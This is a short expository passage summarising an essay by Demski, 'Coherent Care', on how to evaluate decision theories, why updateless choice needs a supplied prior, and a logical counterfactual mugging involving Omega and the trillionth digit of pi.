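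In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski argues that decision theorists should judge a method by its average results in a problem that accurately describes the agent's situation. Updateless choice does best by this standard, but only if someone supplies the right prior for each problem, while its main rivals need only the agent's current beliefs. Demski considers the need for this extra input a real drawback, and asks which mathematical truths the prior should already contain. If the prior contains the trillionth digit of pi, and that digit is odd, even an updateless agent refuses to pay Omega.
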